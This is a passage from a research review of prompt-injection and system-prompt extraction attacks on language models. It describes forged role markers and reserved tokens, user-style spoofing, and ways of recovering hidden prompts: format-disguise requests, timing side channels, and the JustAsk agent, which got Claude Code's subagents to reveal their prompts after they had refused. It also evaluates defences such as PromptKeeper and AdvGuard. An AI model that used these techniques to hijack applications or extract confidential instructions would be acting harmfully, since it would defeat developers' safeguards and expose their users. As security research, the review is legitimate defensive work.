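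Deng and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the measurement, because Deng and colleagues kept only cases in which the attack already worked, and in those cases the probability is so close to 100% that splitting the markers can hardly lower it. On Llama-3.1, the probability measured in the same way fell by 40 points. When Zhan and colleagues instead counted completed attacks on Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points.

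### Why Qwen3-8B differs

With the ordinary split, Qwen3-8B still followed most forged turns, and two further tests show why. In one, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which changed the spelling but not the number of tokens. The attacker's result fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 points on every other model. Qwen3-8B evidently recognises the marker from its spelling, even without the reserved token.

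The other test concerned reasoning, which Qwen3-8B normally writes out before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the success rate of split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while that of reserved markers rose slightly. The advantage of reserved tokens therefore grew from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points. The researchers interpret this to mean that a reserved token directly marks the start of a new turn, whereas with ordinary tokens the model has to infer it from the text. Reasoning thus helped attacks that used split markers, because it let the model recognise a forged boundary that it would otherwise have missed.

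The result for Qwen3-8B also depends on what the forged turns contain, so no single number describes it. With one alternative text, the reserved tokens raised the success rate by 19 points. With another, they made no difference, because every version of the attack succeeded about 94% of the time. On Llama-3.1, the same two texts gave increases of 55 and 62 points, close to the original 58, so the large effect on that model is well established.

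### Where a reserved token gets its force

A model looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training, and computes with that rather than with the token's characters. Zhan and colleagues left the forged prompt unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, the attack was nearly as effective with the vector of a different reserved token (96.1%) and just as effective with the vector of the most similar ordinary token (98.4%). Its effectiveness fell to 58.4% with the average of the vectors of the split pieces. Anything with a sufficiently similar vector therefore had the same effect as the original marker.

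Models seem to learn this response when developers train them to hold conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three conversation-trained models with their base versions, measuring how strongly each version favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. In all three pairs, reserved markers helped the attacker more on the trained version than on the base version, and no base version favoured these markers. During conversation training, the markers appear only where a turn really begins or ends, so a model can learn to rely on them without ever encountering a forged one.

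### Fixing the tokenizer, and what the fix misses

An operator can use this result as a defence by making sure that role markers in untrusted text always reach the model as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have a setting for this, but it only covers tokens that the model's configuration file declares as special. Many configurations add the markers for tool calls and tool responses to the vocabulary without declaring them special, so the setting leaves them intact, even though agents use them to receive untrusted material.

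Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting missed between 1 and 19 markers for tools or reasoning that an attacker could forge. The missed markers are less dangerous than the role markers, since an attack built only from them succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than one that forged a system turn. But on all four models tested, that attack still succeeded 9 to 20 points more often with reserved tokens than with ordinary ones, so switching on the setting removes only part of the advantage that reserved tokens give an attacker.

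A more complete fix is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately and turn off recognition of all reserved tokens in the untrusted text. This needs no training and does not affect normal text. When Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, it changed no tokens. Agents completed 69.0% of their tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The server has to know which parts of the prompt are untrusted, but an application of the kind Rashidi describes loses that information by pasting everything into one user message before tokenization.

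Zhan and colleagues then gave the attacker a chance to adapt. They generated 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers for each model, none of which contained a reserved token, picked the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. The success rates for direct harm were:

| Model | No defence | Defence, six simple respellings | Defence, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
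| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the reserved tokens, as the swaps on Llama-3.1 would suggest. The attacker needs the model's vectors to find such tokens, and anyone can download these for an open-weight model. The tokenizer fix is worth having because it takes almost no effort and weakens the standard attack, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to search for a working spelling.

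All of this applies to open-weight models that operators host themselves. Some hosted services already reject reserved markers in user text, and their customers can't control tokenization.

### Text that sounds like the user

Attacks without any markers also work, and none of this explains why. On Llama-3.1, plain text succeeded in about half of Zhan and colleagues' cases. Ye and colleagues studied the question by applying classifiers, which they call role probes, to a model's internal states.

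Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the role of each token from the model's internal state at that token. They trained it on neutral web text because user turns in ordinary conversations contain questions and requests, while tool turns contain data, so a classifier trained on those could learn the style and ignore the tags. For each model, they took 250 passages and wrapped each one in the tags of every role in turn. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could only learn the difference the tags made inside the model. For any new token, it gives a probability for each role, and they call the probability of the user role "Userness".

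Ye and colleagues next applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four models. With correct tags, user messages had an average Userness of 84% to 99.7%. When they put the whole conversation inside tool tags instead, the average fell by only 3 to 12 points, to between 76% and 88%. The probability of the tool role, which should have been close to 100%, never exceeded 20%. Removing the tags also made little difference.

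To test whether Userness affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues attacked an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 ways. Some framings stated in plain words who was speaking, some used other models' chat headers or slight variations on them, and some gave no hint of a role. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

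Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed. This makes it less likely that framings naming the user as the speaker succeeded for some other reason and just happened to have high Userness. Even a framing's spacing and punctuation could affect both its Userness and its success rate. However, the curve comes only from gpt-oss-20b, which is easy to attack. In a related experiment, it obeyed a standard injection 26% of the time, while the other models obeyed at most 2% of the time. The range from 2% to 70% may be much narrower on a model that resists injections better.

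Later work gives mixed support to the probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt them for newer Qwen and Gemma models in an exploratory test of how much untrusted text in a user message resembled a system message. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the two reported scores were 0.822 and 0.631 for Qwen, and 0.802 and 0.757 for Gemma. This suggests that the probes are less dependable outside the original setting, but it does not refute Ye and colleagues' result, since the test used a different role and a different place in the prompt.

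A probe can also detect information that the model isn't using at that point. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart with a score of about 0.92 on the same scale, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. They then altered the part of the internal state that encoded this difference and checked whether this changed the model's choice of tool. A model processes text through a series of layers. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the alteration never changed the choice, but in layers 18 to 22 it did so in 82% to 98% of cases. A high Userness reading therefore doesn't show on its own that the model will act on it. Ye and colleagues' case rests on the link they found between Userness and successful attacks.

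### How markers and style work together

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags, whereas Zhan and colleagues found that reserved markers account for most of the attack's effect. Two differences between their experiments may explain this apparent contradiction. In Ye and colleagues' test of real conversations, user-like text sat inside tool tags, with no forged user tags. Zhan and colleagues added forged tags that were indistinguishable from real ones. An attacker may do fairly well with style alone and much better with style and genuine-looking tags. The models also differ. Qwen3 is the only family in both sets of results, and it is the one on which Zhan and colleagues found that the text of the markers mattered most.

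*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both. A model could identify every speaker reliably by finding the most recent reserved token and reading the role name after it. Normal training doesn't require this, because style, formatting and reserved tokens all indicate the same role in normal conversations. A model that relies on any mixture of these cues will do equally well until an attacker makes them conflict. To see which cues each model relies on, Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a given message. Some tests used misleading style without false markers, and others used false markers with random text. All the models were often wrong in both kinds of test, but some depended more on style and others on structure.

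They also attacked newer closed models with a combination of user-like text and imitation role markers, which the models received as ordinary tokens. A model may refuse a harmful request whoever makes it, so they first measured how often each model carried out the same request from the real user. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied in 28.6% of cases when the request came from the user and in 29.7% when it was hidden in a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Across six models, the injected request was between 63% and 104% as effective as the user's own. In a simpler test where the attacker's requests were as harmless as the user's, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

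These results show that an attacker doesn't need reserved tokens to pass for the user, even on strong models. The main tests always combined the imitation markers with user-like text, so they don't show how much the markers contributed. The setting also favoured the attacker, who could put any text into the tool result without the tool removing or altering characters. A ratio near 100% means that the model treated the attacker much like the user, including when it refused, not that nearly every attack succeeded.

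Edelman and colleagues point out that Zhan and colleagues found ordinary-token markers much weaker. The results may differ because Edelman and colleagues tested more capable models, which may work out from the text that a new turn has begun, as Qwen3-8B did when it was allowed to reason. If so, the tokenizer fix will protect less as models improve. Training models to respect roles may help, but in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, training against misleading style left models vulnerable to misleading structure.

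### What a developer's own template changes

These experiments vary the chat template, and none gives the attacker a secret separator invented by a developer. A model has seen its role markers at every turn in its conversation training, while an invented separator has no reserved token and gets its meaning from the instruction that names it. The 39 to 66 points that Zhan and colleagues measured therefore have no direct equivalent in an application template, where an attacker who learns a secret separator gains only what the model can infer from the text.

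That gain could still be large. Split markers are also ordinary text, and on Qwen3-8B attacks that used them succeeded 48 to 55 points more often than attacks in plain text, but the model had already seen the markers' spelling in training. Choi and colleagues' nonces are more like a secret separator because the models had never seen them. Guessing the nonce correctly made a difference in one of their tests but not in the other. The value of a secret separator probably depends on how the application uses it, so the developer would have to measure it for each application.

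Keeping the application template secret also does not hide the chat template. An attacker who never discovers the developer's separator can still forge the model's role markers, include several models' markers in one text, or write in the style of a user. A developer who tests a secret separator only against attacks that target it will overestimate how much protection it gives.

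## Experiments on recovering hidden system prompts

To imitate a developer's separator, an attacker first has to find out what it is. The system prompt usually names it, and researchers have recovered system prompts in several ways. The simplest is to get the model to repeat its instructions, either verbatim or in another form, such as a translation. Researchers have also inferred prompts from the model's answers to everyday questions, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, the replies that a filter blocks, and the time a reply takes.

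| What the attacker observes | Access needed | How the attacker can check a guess | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions repeated in a reply | Ordinary use of the application | Compare replies to differently worded requests | Often the exact text |
| Instructions in another language, code or file format | Ordinary use | Reverse the change and compare several versions | Exact text, a paraphrase or fragments |
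| Answers to everyday questions | Ordinary use, and a model trained to reconstruct prompts | Give the guess to a similar model and compare its answers | The meaning and some of the wording |
| Next-token probabilities | An interface that reports them | Give the guess to the same model and compare the probabilities | Approximate wording |
| Blocked replies | Ordinary use of a service that blocks replies resembling its prompt | Get the model to repeat the guess and see whether the service blocks it | One detail at a time |
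| Response times | A cache shared with other customers | See whether a guessed opening gets a faster reply | The exact opening, piece by piece |

Only the methods that recover exact text can be expected to reveal a separator. The experiments measure how much of the whole prompt the attacker recovers, and none reports results for separators alone.

### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

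By 2023, users had posted what they believed were the hidden prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, but outsiders had no originals to compare them with. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used known prompts as the hidden prompts, so they could check each extraction against the original. They took the prompts from three public collections and tested 11 language models, with up to 105 requests per prompt. They wrote five of these requests themselves and used GPT-4 to produce the rest by paraphrasing. An extraction counted as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt, and as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

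Averaged over the three collections, the approximate success rate was between 68% and 95%, depending on the model. On GPT-4, the approximate success rate was 86.0% and the exact rate was 63.3%, and an attack cost less than a dollar per prompt. GPT-4 received the system prompt and the user's message in separate roles, but this did not keep the prompt secret.

A real attacker cannot check an extraction against the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. They reasoned that a language model is unlikely to invent the same text in response to different requests. They trained the estimator on 16,000 extractions of known prompts. On most models, more than 90% of the extractions it rated as near-certain were correct, and on Alpaca-7B about 80% were.

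Extractions that match one another may still be inaccurate. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and compared the results with a version that had been public for nine days. The extractions matched one another, but they all lacked the same three sentences of the public version and contained one extra sentence. Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime, or the model may have made the same mistakes each time.

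An extracted prompt can also help an attacker identify the language model behind an application. Zhang and colleagues gave their extracted prompts to six candidate models and chose the one whose replies most resembled the application's. They chose correctly in 71.7% of 60 cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing. If the model is open-weight, identifying it also reveals its chat template.

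These tests put the user's text after the system prompt, as many applications do. Zhang and colleagues expect extraction to be harder when an application inserts the user's text into the middle of its instructions, but they did not test this.

Two years later, newer models still disclosed their prompts when they weren't instructed not to. Das, Amini and Wu tested five models on three sets of prompts in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025). One kind of request set out steps for the model to follow, another gave examples of the desired output, and a third hid the request between harmless questions. They converted each reply and the real prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A reply counted as a success if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, the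 best request succeeded on up to 99% of prompts with GPT-4, and on 41% to 80% with the newer GPT-4.1.

### Asking for another format

A service can compare each reply with its system prompt and return nothing if they share five words in a row. When Zhang and colleagues tried this filter, plain requests for the prompt no longer worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Vicuna-13B. They then asked models to disguise the text in a way the attacker could reverse, for example by adding symbols between the words. With the filter still on, this recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B and 24% to 46% from Vicuna-33B. It recovered almost none from Alpaca-7B, the smallest of the three, because that model couldn't follow the instructions for disguising its output.

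Changing the requested format can also affect whether a model refuses. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (April 2026) covers seven models and 46 system prompts containing confidential details. The researchers kept only prompts that the models had not revealed when asked directly. They then asked for the same instructions in various encodings and file formats, and another model judged whether the replies leaked anything.

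The researchers also tested a defence, in which a reasoning model rewrote each prompt's short confidentiality notice as a set of explicit rules. These rules forbade any output from which someone could reconstruct the secret, and took priority over anything the user asked for. The table gives the leak rates before and after rewriting for two formats: YAML, which is common in configuration files, and Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The rates for the last three models imply that the researchers tested them on only 29 to 34 of the prompts.

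| Model | YAML, original prompt | YAML, rewritten prompt | Base64, original prompt | Base64, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% | 63.0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.8% | 34.8% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.1% | 54.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Small | 65.5% | 24.1% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
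| Granite 4.0 | 50.0% | 29.4% | 26.5% | 0% |

Asking for the system prompt as a configuration file worked far better than asking for it in encoded form, even though a configuration file is readable text and hides very little. The request apparently succeeded because it looked like a routine formatting task. Small changes in wording had a large effect, so a developer who tests only one version of a request can easily underestimate the risk.

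These rates don't measure how often an attacker would get the whole prompt, because the judge also counted fragments and paraphrases as leaks. Rewriting helped on every model in the table, but not against every format. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the success rate of requests for text with letters swapped for similar-looking digits rose slightly after the rewrite, from 60.9% to 65.2%.

### Working backwards from answers, probabilities and timing

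An attacker can also learn about a system prompt without asking for it. The output2prompt method collects an assistant's answers to everyday questions, such as what it can help with, and uses a trained model to reconstruct the prompt from them. Ordinary users ask the same questions, so a filter on incoming messages has little to detect.

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested this method on Llama-3.1 8B, using 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT. On a 100-point scale for words shared with the original prompts, the reconstructions scored 33.6, compared with 22.0 when the model had no system prompt. On a similar scale for matching phrases, they scored 5.4, compared with 1.9 with no prompt. Reconstructions from direct requests scored 56.3 for words and 31.0 for phrases. Everyday answers therefore reveal the gist of a prompt and some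 of its vocabulary, but rarely its exact wording, and there is no reason for them to contain a separator.

In language model inversion, a second model can learn to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the probabilities that the first model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more detail than the reply because the prompt affects all of them, including those of tokens that never appear in the reply. However, the attacker needs an interface that reports the probabilities, and many commercial services restrict this. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface gave only the five most likely tokens at each position.

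Response times can also reveal the text of a prompt. Providers often cache the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with exactly the same tokens, so the reply starts sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guessed opening and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that someone else's prompt recently began the same way, and the attacker can then extend the guess.

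This method can recover exact text, but only in order from the first token, and each guess depends on every earlier token being right. Stock phrases are therefore much easier to find than an arbitrary separator. A provider can prevent the attack by giving each customer a separate cache. Changing the separator with every request also limits the attack, because requests stop matching where the separator first appears.

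### JustAsk and its 100% success rate

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that decides for itself how to extract a prompt. The agent, JustAsk, has 14 strategies for single messages and 14 for longer conversations. The researchers wrote these strategies in advance, and the agent learns which to use on each target. It calculates a score for each strategy and picks the highest:

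score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term raises the score of strategies the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, for example, a strategy that worked three times out of five scores 0.6 + 0.96, or 1.56. One that failed on its only trial scores 0 + 2.15, so the agent retries that one first. The agent had 20 attempts per model but met the criterion for success on the first attempt for 85% of models, so it rarely needed to learn which strategies worked.

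The project began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passes parts of its work to specialised subagents. When Zheng and colleagues asked, the main agent disclosed its own system prompt, but the subagents refused to disclose theirs. The researchers then told the main agent to use extraction strategies on the subagents, and it obtained their prompts too. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens. Others had already recovered Claude Code's prompts by decompiling the program, so the researchers could compare the two versions. For the subagent that explores files, the cosine similarity between them was 0.94. The wording differed, but both versions contained the same main rules.

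Zheng and colleagues then ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They had no original prompts for most of these, so they measured consistency instead. One score compared repeated answers to the same strategy, and another compared answers to different strategies. They counted an extraction as successful if the average cosine similarity was at least 0.7. All 41 models met this threshold, so the reported success rate was 100%.

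### Whether consistent answers come from a hidden prompt

The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold. It would have been 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after looking at how the scores of successful and failed attempts were distributed, and the lowest score among the 41 models was 0.715.

Answers can also score high when there is no hidden prompt. Developers train most assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model can describe these principles in similar terms each time even if they aren't in its input. In an example that Zheng and colleagues use to explain the measure, two answers name the same developer, list these principles and mention refusing harmful requests. They score 0.891 and count as a successful extraction, although many assistants could give such answers without a system prompt.

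The researchers' own grading supports this concern. They classed 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning they contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules, and only the one from Grok 4.1 Fast contained actual prompt text. That extraction included the tags around a section of the prompt, so it revealed part of the layout. Its cosine similarity to the official prompt, which xAI had published, was 0.89.

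Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer but still counted as successes. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, gave its developer as StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the strategy, yet its consistency score was 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training on text from other companies' models. If they are right, at least this part of the "extracted" prompts came from training rather than hidden instructions.

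Some of the 41 models may also have had no hidden prompt to extract. A developer who calls a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt. Some providers may add their own instructions, but Zheng and colleagues do not establish that all the models had any. If a model has no hidden prompt, even a perfectly consistent answer is only the model's description of its usual behaviour.

The records also have problems. According to a note to the full results, the researchers recorded the first kind of consistency for two models and the second for 32, but the results list both for all 41 models. The log for MiniMax M2.1 shows only one extraction and no further validation, so there was nothing to compare it with.

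Zheng and colleagues defend the measure with tests on known prompts, in which consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the original. This shows that consistency can track accuracy when there is a prompt to recover. To find out how often it gives a false positive, they would also have to run the procedure on models known to have no system prompt.

Jiang and colleagues ran something close to this control. They asked Llama-3.1 8B to disclose a system prompt it did not have, and compared its replies with real prompts from the GPT Store. The average cosine similarity was still 73.2 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, compared with 83.0 for prompts reconstructed from everyday answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues' 0.7 because they come from a different embedding model, but similarity can clearly be high even when nothing has leaked.

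JustAsk's more modest results on known prompts are better evidence. For two coding tools with public source code, the prompts it recovered had similarity scores of 0.872 (Gemini CLI) and 0.671 (Codex CLI) when compared with the real ones. In another test, Zheng and colleagues hid a 1,168-token prompt in four models and allowed three attempts. A fixed catalogue of older requests scored higher than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 to 0.752) and Gemini Flash (0.941 to 0.812). The two were almost equal on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk did slightly better on GPT-4o.

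An agent can therefore recover much of the content of some hidden prompts, but there is little evidence that it recovered 41 of them, or that the text it recovers is usually exact enough to copy a separator from.

### Instructions not to disclose

The cheapest defence is to tell the model to keep its system prompt confidential. Das and colleagues compared such an instruction with a filter that blocks replies containing the prompt or long pieces of it. The ranges cover their three sets of prompts, with the most successful request for each set:

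| Model | No defence | Instruction not to disclose | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93–99% | 0–17% | 2–32% |
| Falcon-3 7B | 76–95% | 1–79% | 2–7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 83–89% | 65–75% | 2–21% |
| GPT-4 | 87–99% | 0% | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41–80% | 0% | 0–2% |

The instruction stopped every attack on the two OpenAI models but made little difference on Gemma-2. Das and colleagues ran TxGemma, a version of Gemma-2 that Google adapted for research on medical treatments, so the result may not hold for the ordinary model. With the instruction, each model's success rate on each set of prompts is identical to two decimal places for all three kinds of request, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they had tested each kind separately. The filter's results apply only to requests for the original wording, since they did not try the disguised output that got past Zhang and colleagues'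 filter.

Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit from a similar instruction. They hid known prompts in four models and measured how closely JustAsk's extractions resembled them. The average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a one-sentence instruction not to disclose the prompt, a reduction of 6.0%. On Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction raised the similarity slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer instruction, describing extraction strategies and how to respond to them, reduced the average to 0.587, 18.4% below the level with no defence. This instruction listed the same strategies that JustAsk uses, so it might do worse against an attacker using new ones.

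The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Das and colleagues counted an extraction only if its similarity was at least 0.9. JustAsk's undefended average of 0.719 would have counted as a failure. An instruction can stop a model from producing near-exact copies of its prompt without stopping it from describing its general behaviour.

It is also hard to judge whether 18.4% is a small reduction. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, direct requests scored 91.0 without a defence and 73.2 when the model had no system prompt, so even perfect secrecy would have lowered the score by only about 20%. If a model without the prompt would score similarly high on Zheng and colleagues' measure, their longer instruction may have removed most of the real leakage. Their test prompts consisted largely of common principles, which a model could partly reproduce without reading them. They conclude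 from similarities above 0.5 that attackers could still extract substantial information, but they did not measure how a model without the prompt would score.

A defensive instruction offers less protection when the attacker never asks for the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that one such instruction was effective in 18% of cases against requests to reveal the prompt, but in none against output2prompt, which makes no such request.

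### Checking replies without revealing the check

Jiang and colleagues' own defence, PromptKeeper, checks each reply before the user sees it. It scores the reply by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, given the system prompt, the user's question and the preceding tokens. Beforehand, the developer collects replies generated with and without the system prompt and calculates the typical range of scores for each group. If a new reply's score fits the range for replies generated with the system prompt, PromptKeeper treats the reply as a leak.

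Blocking replies that contain parts of the hidden prompt would create a new leak, because an attacker can learn from which replies are blocked. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose hidden prompt set a limit of 100 words. The attacker got the model to repeat sentences that each stated a different limit, between 20 and 200. The service blocked only the sentences with a number close to 100, which revealed the limit. An attacker with a list of possible separators could use the same method against a service that blocks any reply containing the right one.

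PromptKeeper generates a new reply with a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email test, the assistant then repeated every sentence, including those with the correct limit, so the attacker could no longer tell which limit was right.

On Llama-3.1 8B, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity of extracted prompts to the originals from 91.0 to 73.1, practically the same as with no system prompt. Against output2prompt, it reduced the score from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for no prompt, so a little information still leaked. When PromptKeeper replaces a reply, however, the new one does not follow the developer's instructions. A strict setting also replaces some harmless replies, because every useful reply depends on the system prompt to some extent.

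The method needs token probabilities, which a developer using a closed model may not be able to get. It also needs separate measurements for each system prompt, so it is awkward to combine with a prompt that changes on every request. A developer with a limited set of templates could, however, measure each one in advance.

### Looking for related questions

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, which instead looks for signs of extraction in the user's messages. It needs no access to the system prompt, the replies or the model's internals. A classifier first checks each message on its own and can block an obvious attempt. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a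 growing group of linked messages. Once a group has at least 30 messages, AdvGuard checks whether it is unusually large and closely linked. If so, a second classifier examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods with harmless messages, using one attack query for every nine harmless messages. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.40% of the harmless messages. When the harmless messages came from real conversations, where people ask follow-up questions, it caught every attack query and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of the harmless ones.

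Those false-positive rates could be a problem in a real service, where attacks are probably much rarer than one message in ten. If only one message in a thousand belonged to an attack, a rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every attack message caught. Some of these false alarms would lock legitimate users out of their sessions.

Nayan and colleagues also used AdvGuard to defend four small open-weight models against two automated attacks that adapt to the models' replies. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time. With AdvGuard, they recovered it at most 1% of the time, about the same as with PromptKeeper.

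The minimum of 30 linked messages is a serious limitation because JustAsk had only 20 attempts per model and usually stopped after one. Against such an attacker, AdvGuard must rely on the classifier that checks messages one at a time. In one test, this classifier alone caught at least 95% of extraction attempts from published collections, but in another it caught only 69%.

Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their messages over several accounts or unconnected sessions. They argue that spreading messages this way makes an attack slower and more expensive, because successful extraction usually takes repeated refinement. However, Zhang and colleagues' attack did not refine its requests. The service started afresh after each request, and the attacker compared the answers afterwards. Someone could send the same requests from separate accounts without making them less effective,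 and AdvGuard would have no group of messages to analyse.

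## What has been seen in deployed products

In the attack Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker first probes an application and then writes an injection to match its layout. Laboratory experiments usually test only one of these steps. Even Zheng and colleagues, who got Claude Code's main agent to extract its subagents' prompts, stopped once they had the text. Studies of real applications can show whether attackers use what they learn, and sometimes whether it helps them.

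### HouYi, an early tool that probed before it attacked

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, first tried three existing kinds of attack on ten commercial products, including writing assistants, code generators and business tools. The attacks were a plain command, a command after escape characters such as line breaks, and a command to ignore the earlier text. They had no effect on seven of the products. Of the other three, two were general chatbots, which are meant to answer questions anyway, and one was a code generator that put the requested words into a web page.

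Many of the applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, so a command to ignore the instructions was analysed too. Others displayed only replies in a set format, or timed out if the model took too long. On the code generator, the attack looked more promising once Liu and colleagues also asked for the answer in the format the application displayed. The model had apparently been susceptible all along, but the interface had hidden the result.

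Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a tool that studies an application before attacking it. HouYi sends the application example questions from its documentation and records the replies. A language model infers from these records what the application is for, what kind of questions it takes, and whether the questions and replies follow a format. HouYi then writes an attack in three parts: an ordinary input for that application, a passage meant to end the application's own task, and the attacker's request. If the attack fails, HouYi rewrites the first two parts and tries again.

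The tool succeeded on 31 of 36 applications, including eight of the original ten. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, among them Notion, whose product had more than 20 million users. Of the five applications where it failed, three ran models specialised for a single task, and another reworked the model's output heavily before displaying it.

HouYi inferred the application's purpose and format, which is much less than its layout. None of its questions were about separators or the order in which the application joined its texts. Liu and colleagues obtained an apparent system prompt from only 13 of the 31 vulnerable applications. They marked this test as not applicable to the other 18, some of which may not have had a conventional prompt. All 18 still wrote code or spam for the attacker, so taking over an application evidently didn't require a copy of its prompt.

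Liu and colleagues did not test HouYi without the inference step, so it is unclear how much the probing contributed to the 31 successes. They compared three ways of writing the passage that ends the application's task. Sentences that referred to the task worked on more applications than escape characters did. This fits the idea that knowing the task helps, but such sentences may also be more persuasive for other reasons. The improvement over the first trial is also hard to interpret, because HouYi matched the output format, kept answers short and revised failed attempts as well as inferring the task. Liu and colleagues report that HouYi got past six kinds of defence, including random strings around the user's text, but they give no success rates.

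### Players who attacked one another's prompts

In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected more than 126,000 attacks from an online game in which players tried to break into one another's simulated bank accounts. Each player protected an account with a secret access code and two pieces of text, which the game placed before and after whatever an attacker typed, so attackers were filling in the middle of a fixed template. They could not see the code or the surrounding text, and won if GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it granted access.

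Some players extracted a prompt and then used it. Defenders often wrote the access code into their prompts, which encouraged attackers to extract the prompt and enter the code. To find such cases, Toyer and colleagues looked for attacks where the model's reply contained the exact code or the attacker entered it immediately afterward. They identified 2,326 suspected extraction attacks, and 1,586 suspected hijacks that made the model grant access without the code.

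These numbers don't measure how often players completed both steps, since an attack could count as an extraction even if nobody used the code afterwards. The two totals are also not comparable, because Toyer and colleagues discarded any hijack that players had used against only one account but did not apply this rule to extractions.

Players who extracted a prompt were also looking for a password, which they could enter without forging a boundary. Because the model's replies varied slightly, an attacker sometimes had to enter the right password several times or rephrase it. Wang and colleagues' assumption that a right guess always succeeds would not have held even here.

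To escape the surrounding text, players mostly used methods that would work on any prompt. Some defenders put delimiters around the slot, but attackers often began with long runs of a repeated character or a line suggesting that the preceding text was ambiguous or wrong. In a rough automatic grouping of 3,912 successful attacks, 304 used repeated characters and 193 used such a line. In the largest group, with 374 attacks, attackers simply asked or ordered the model to comply.

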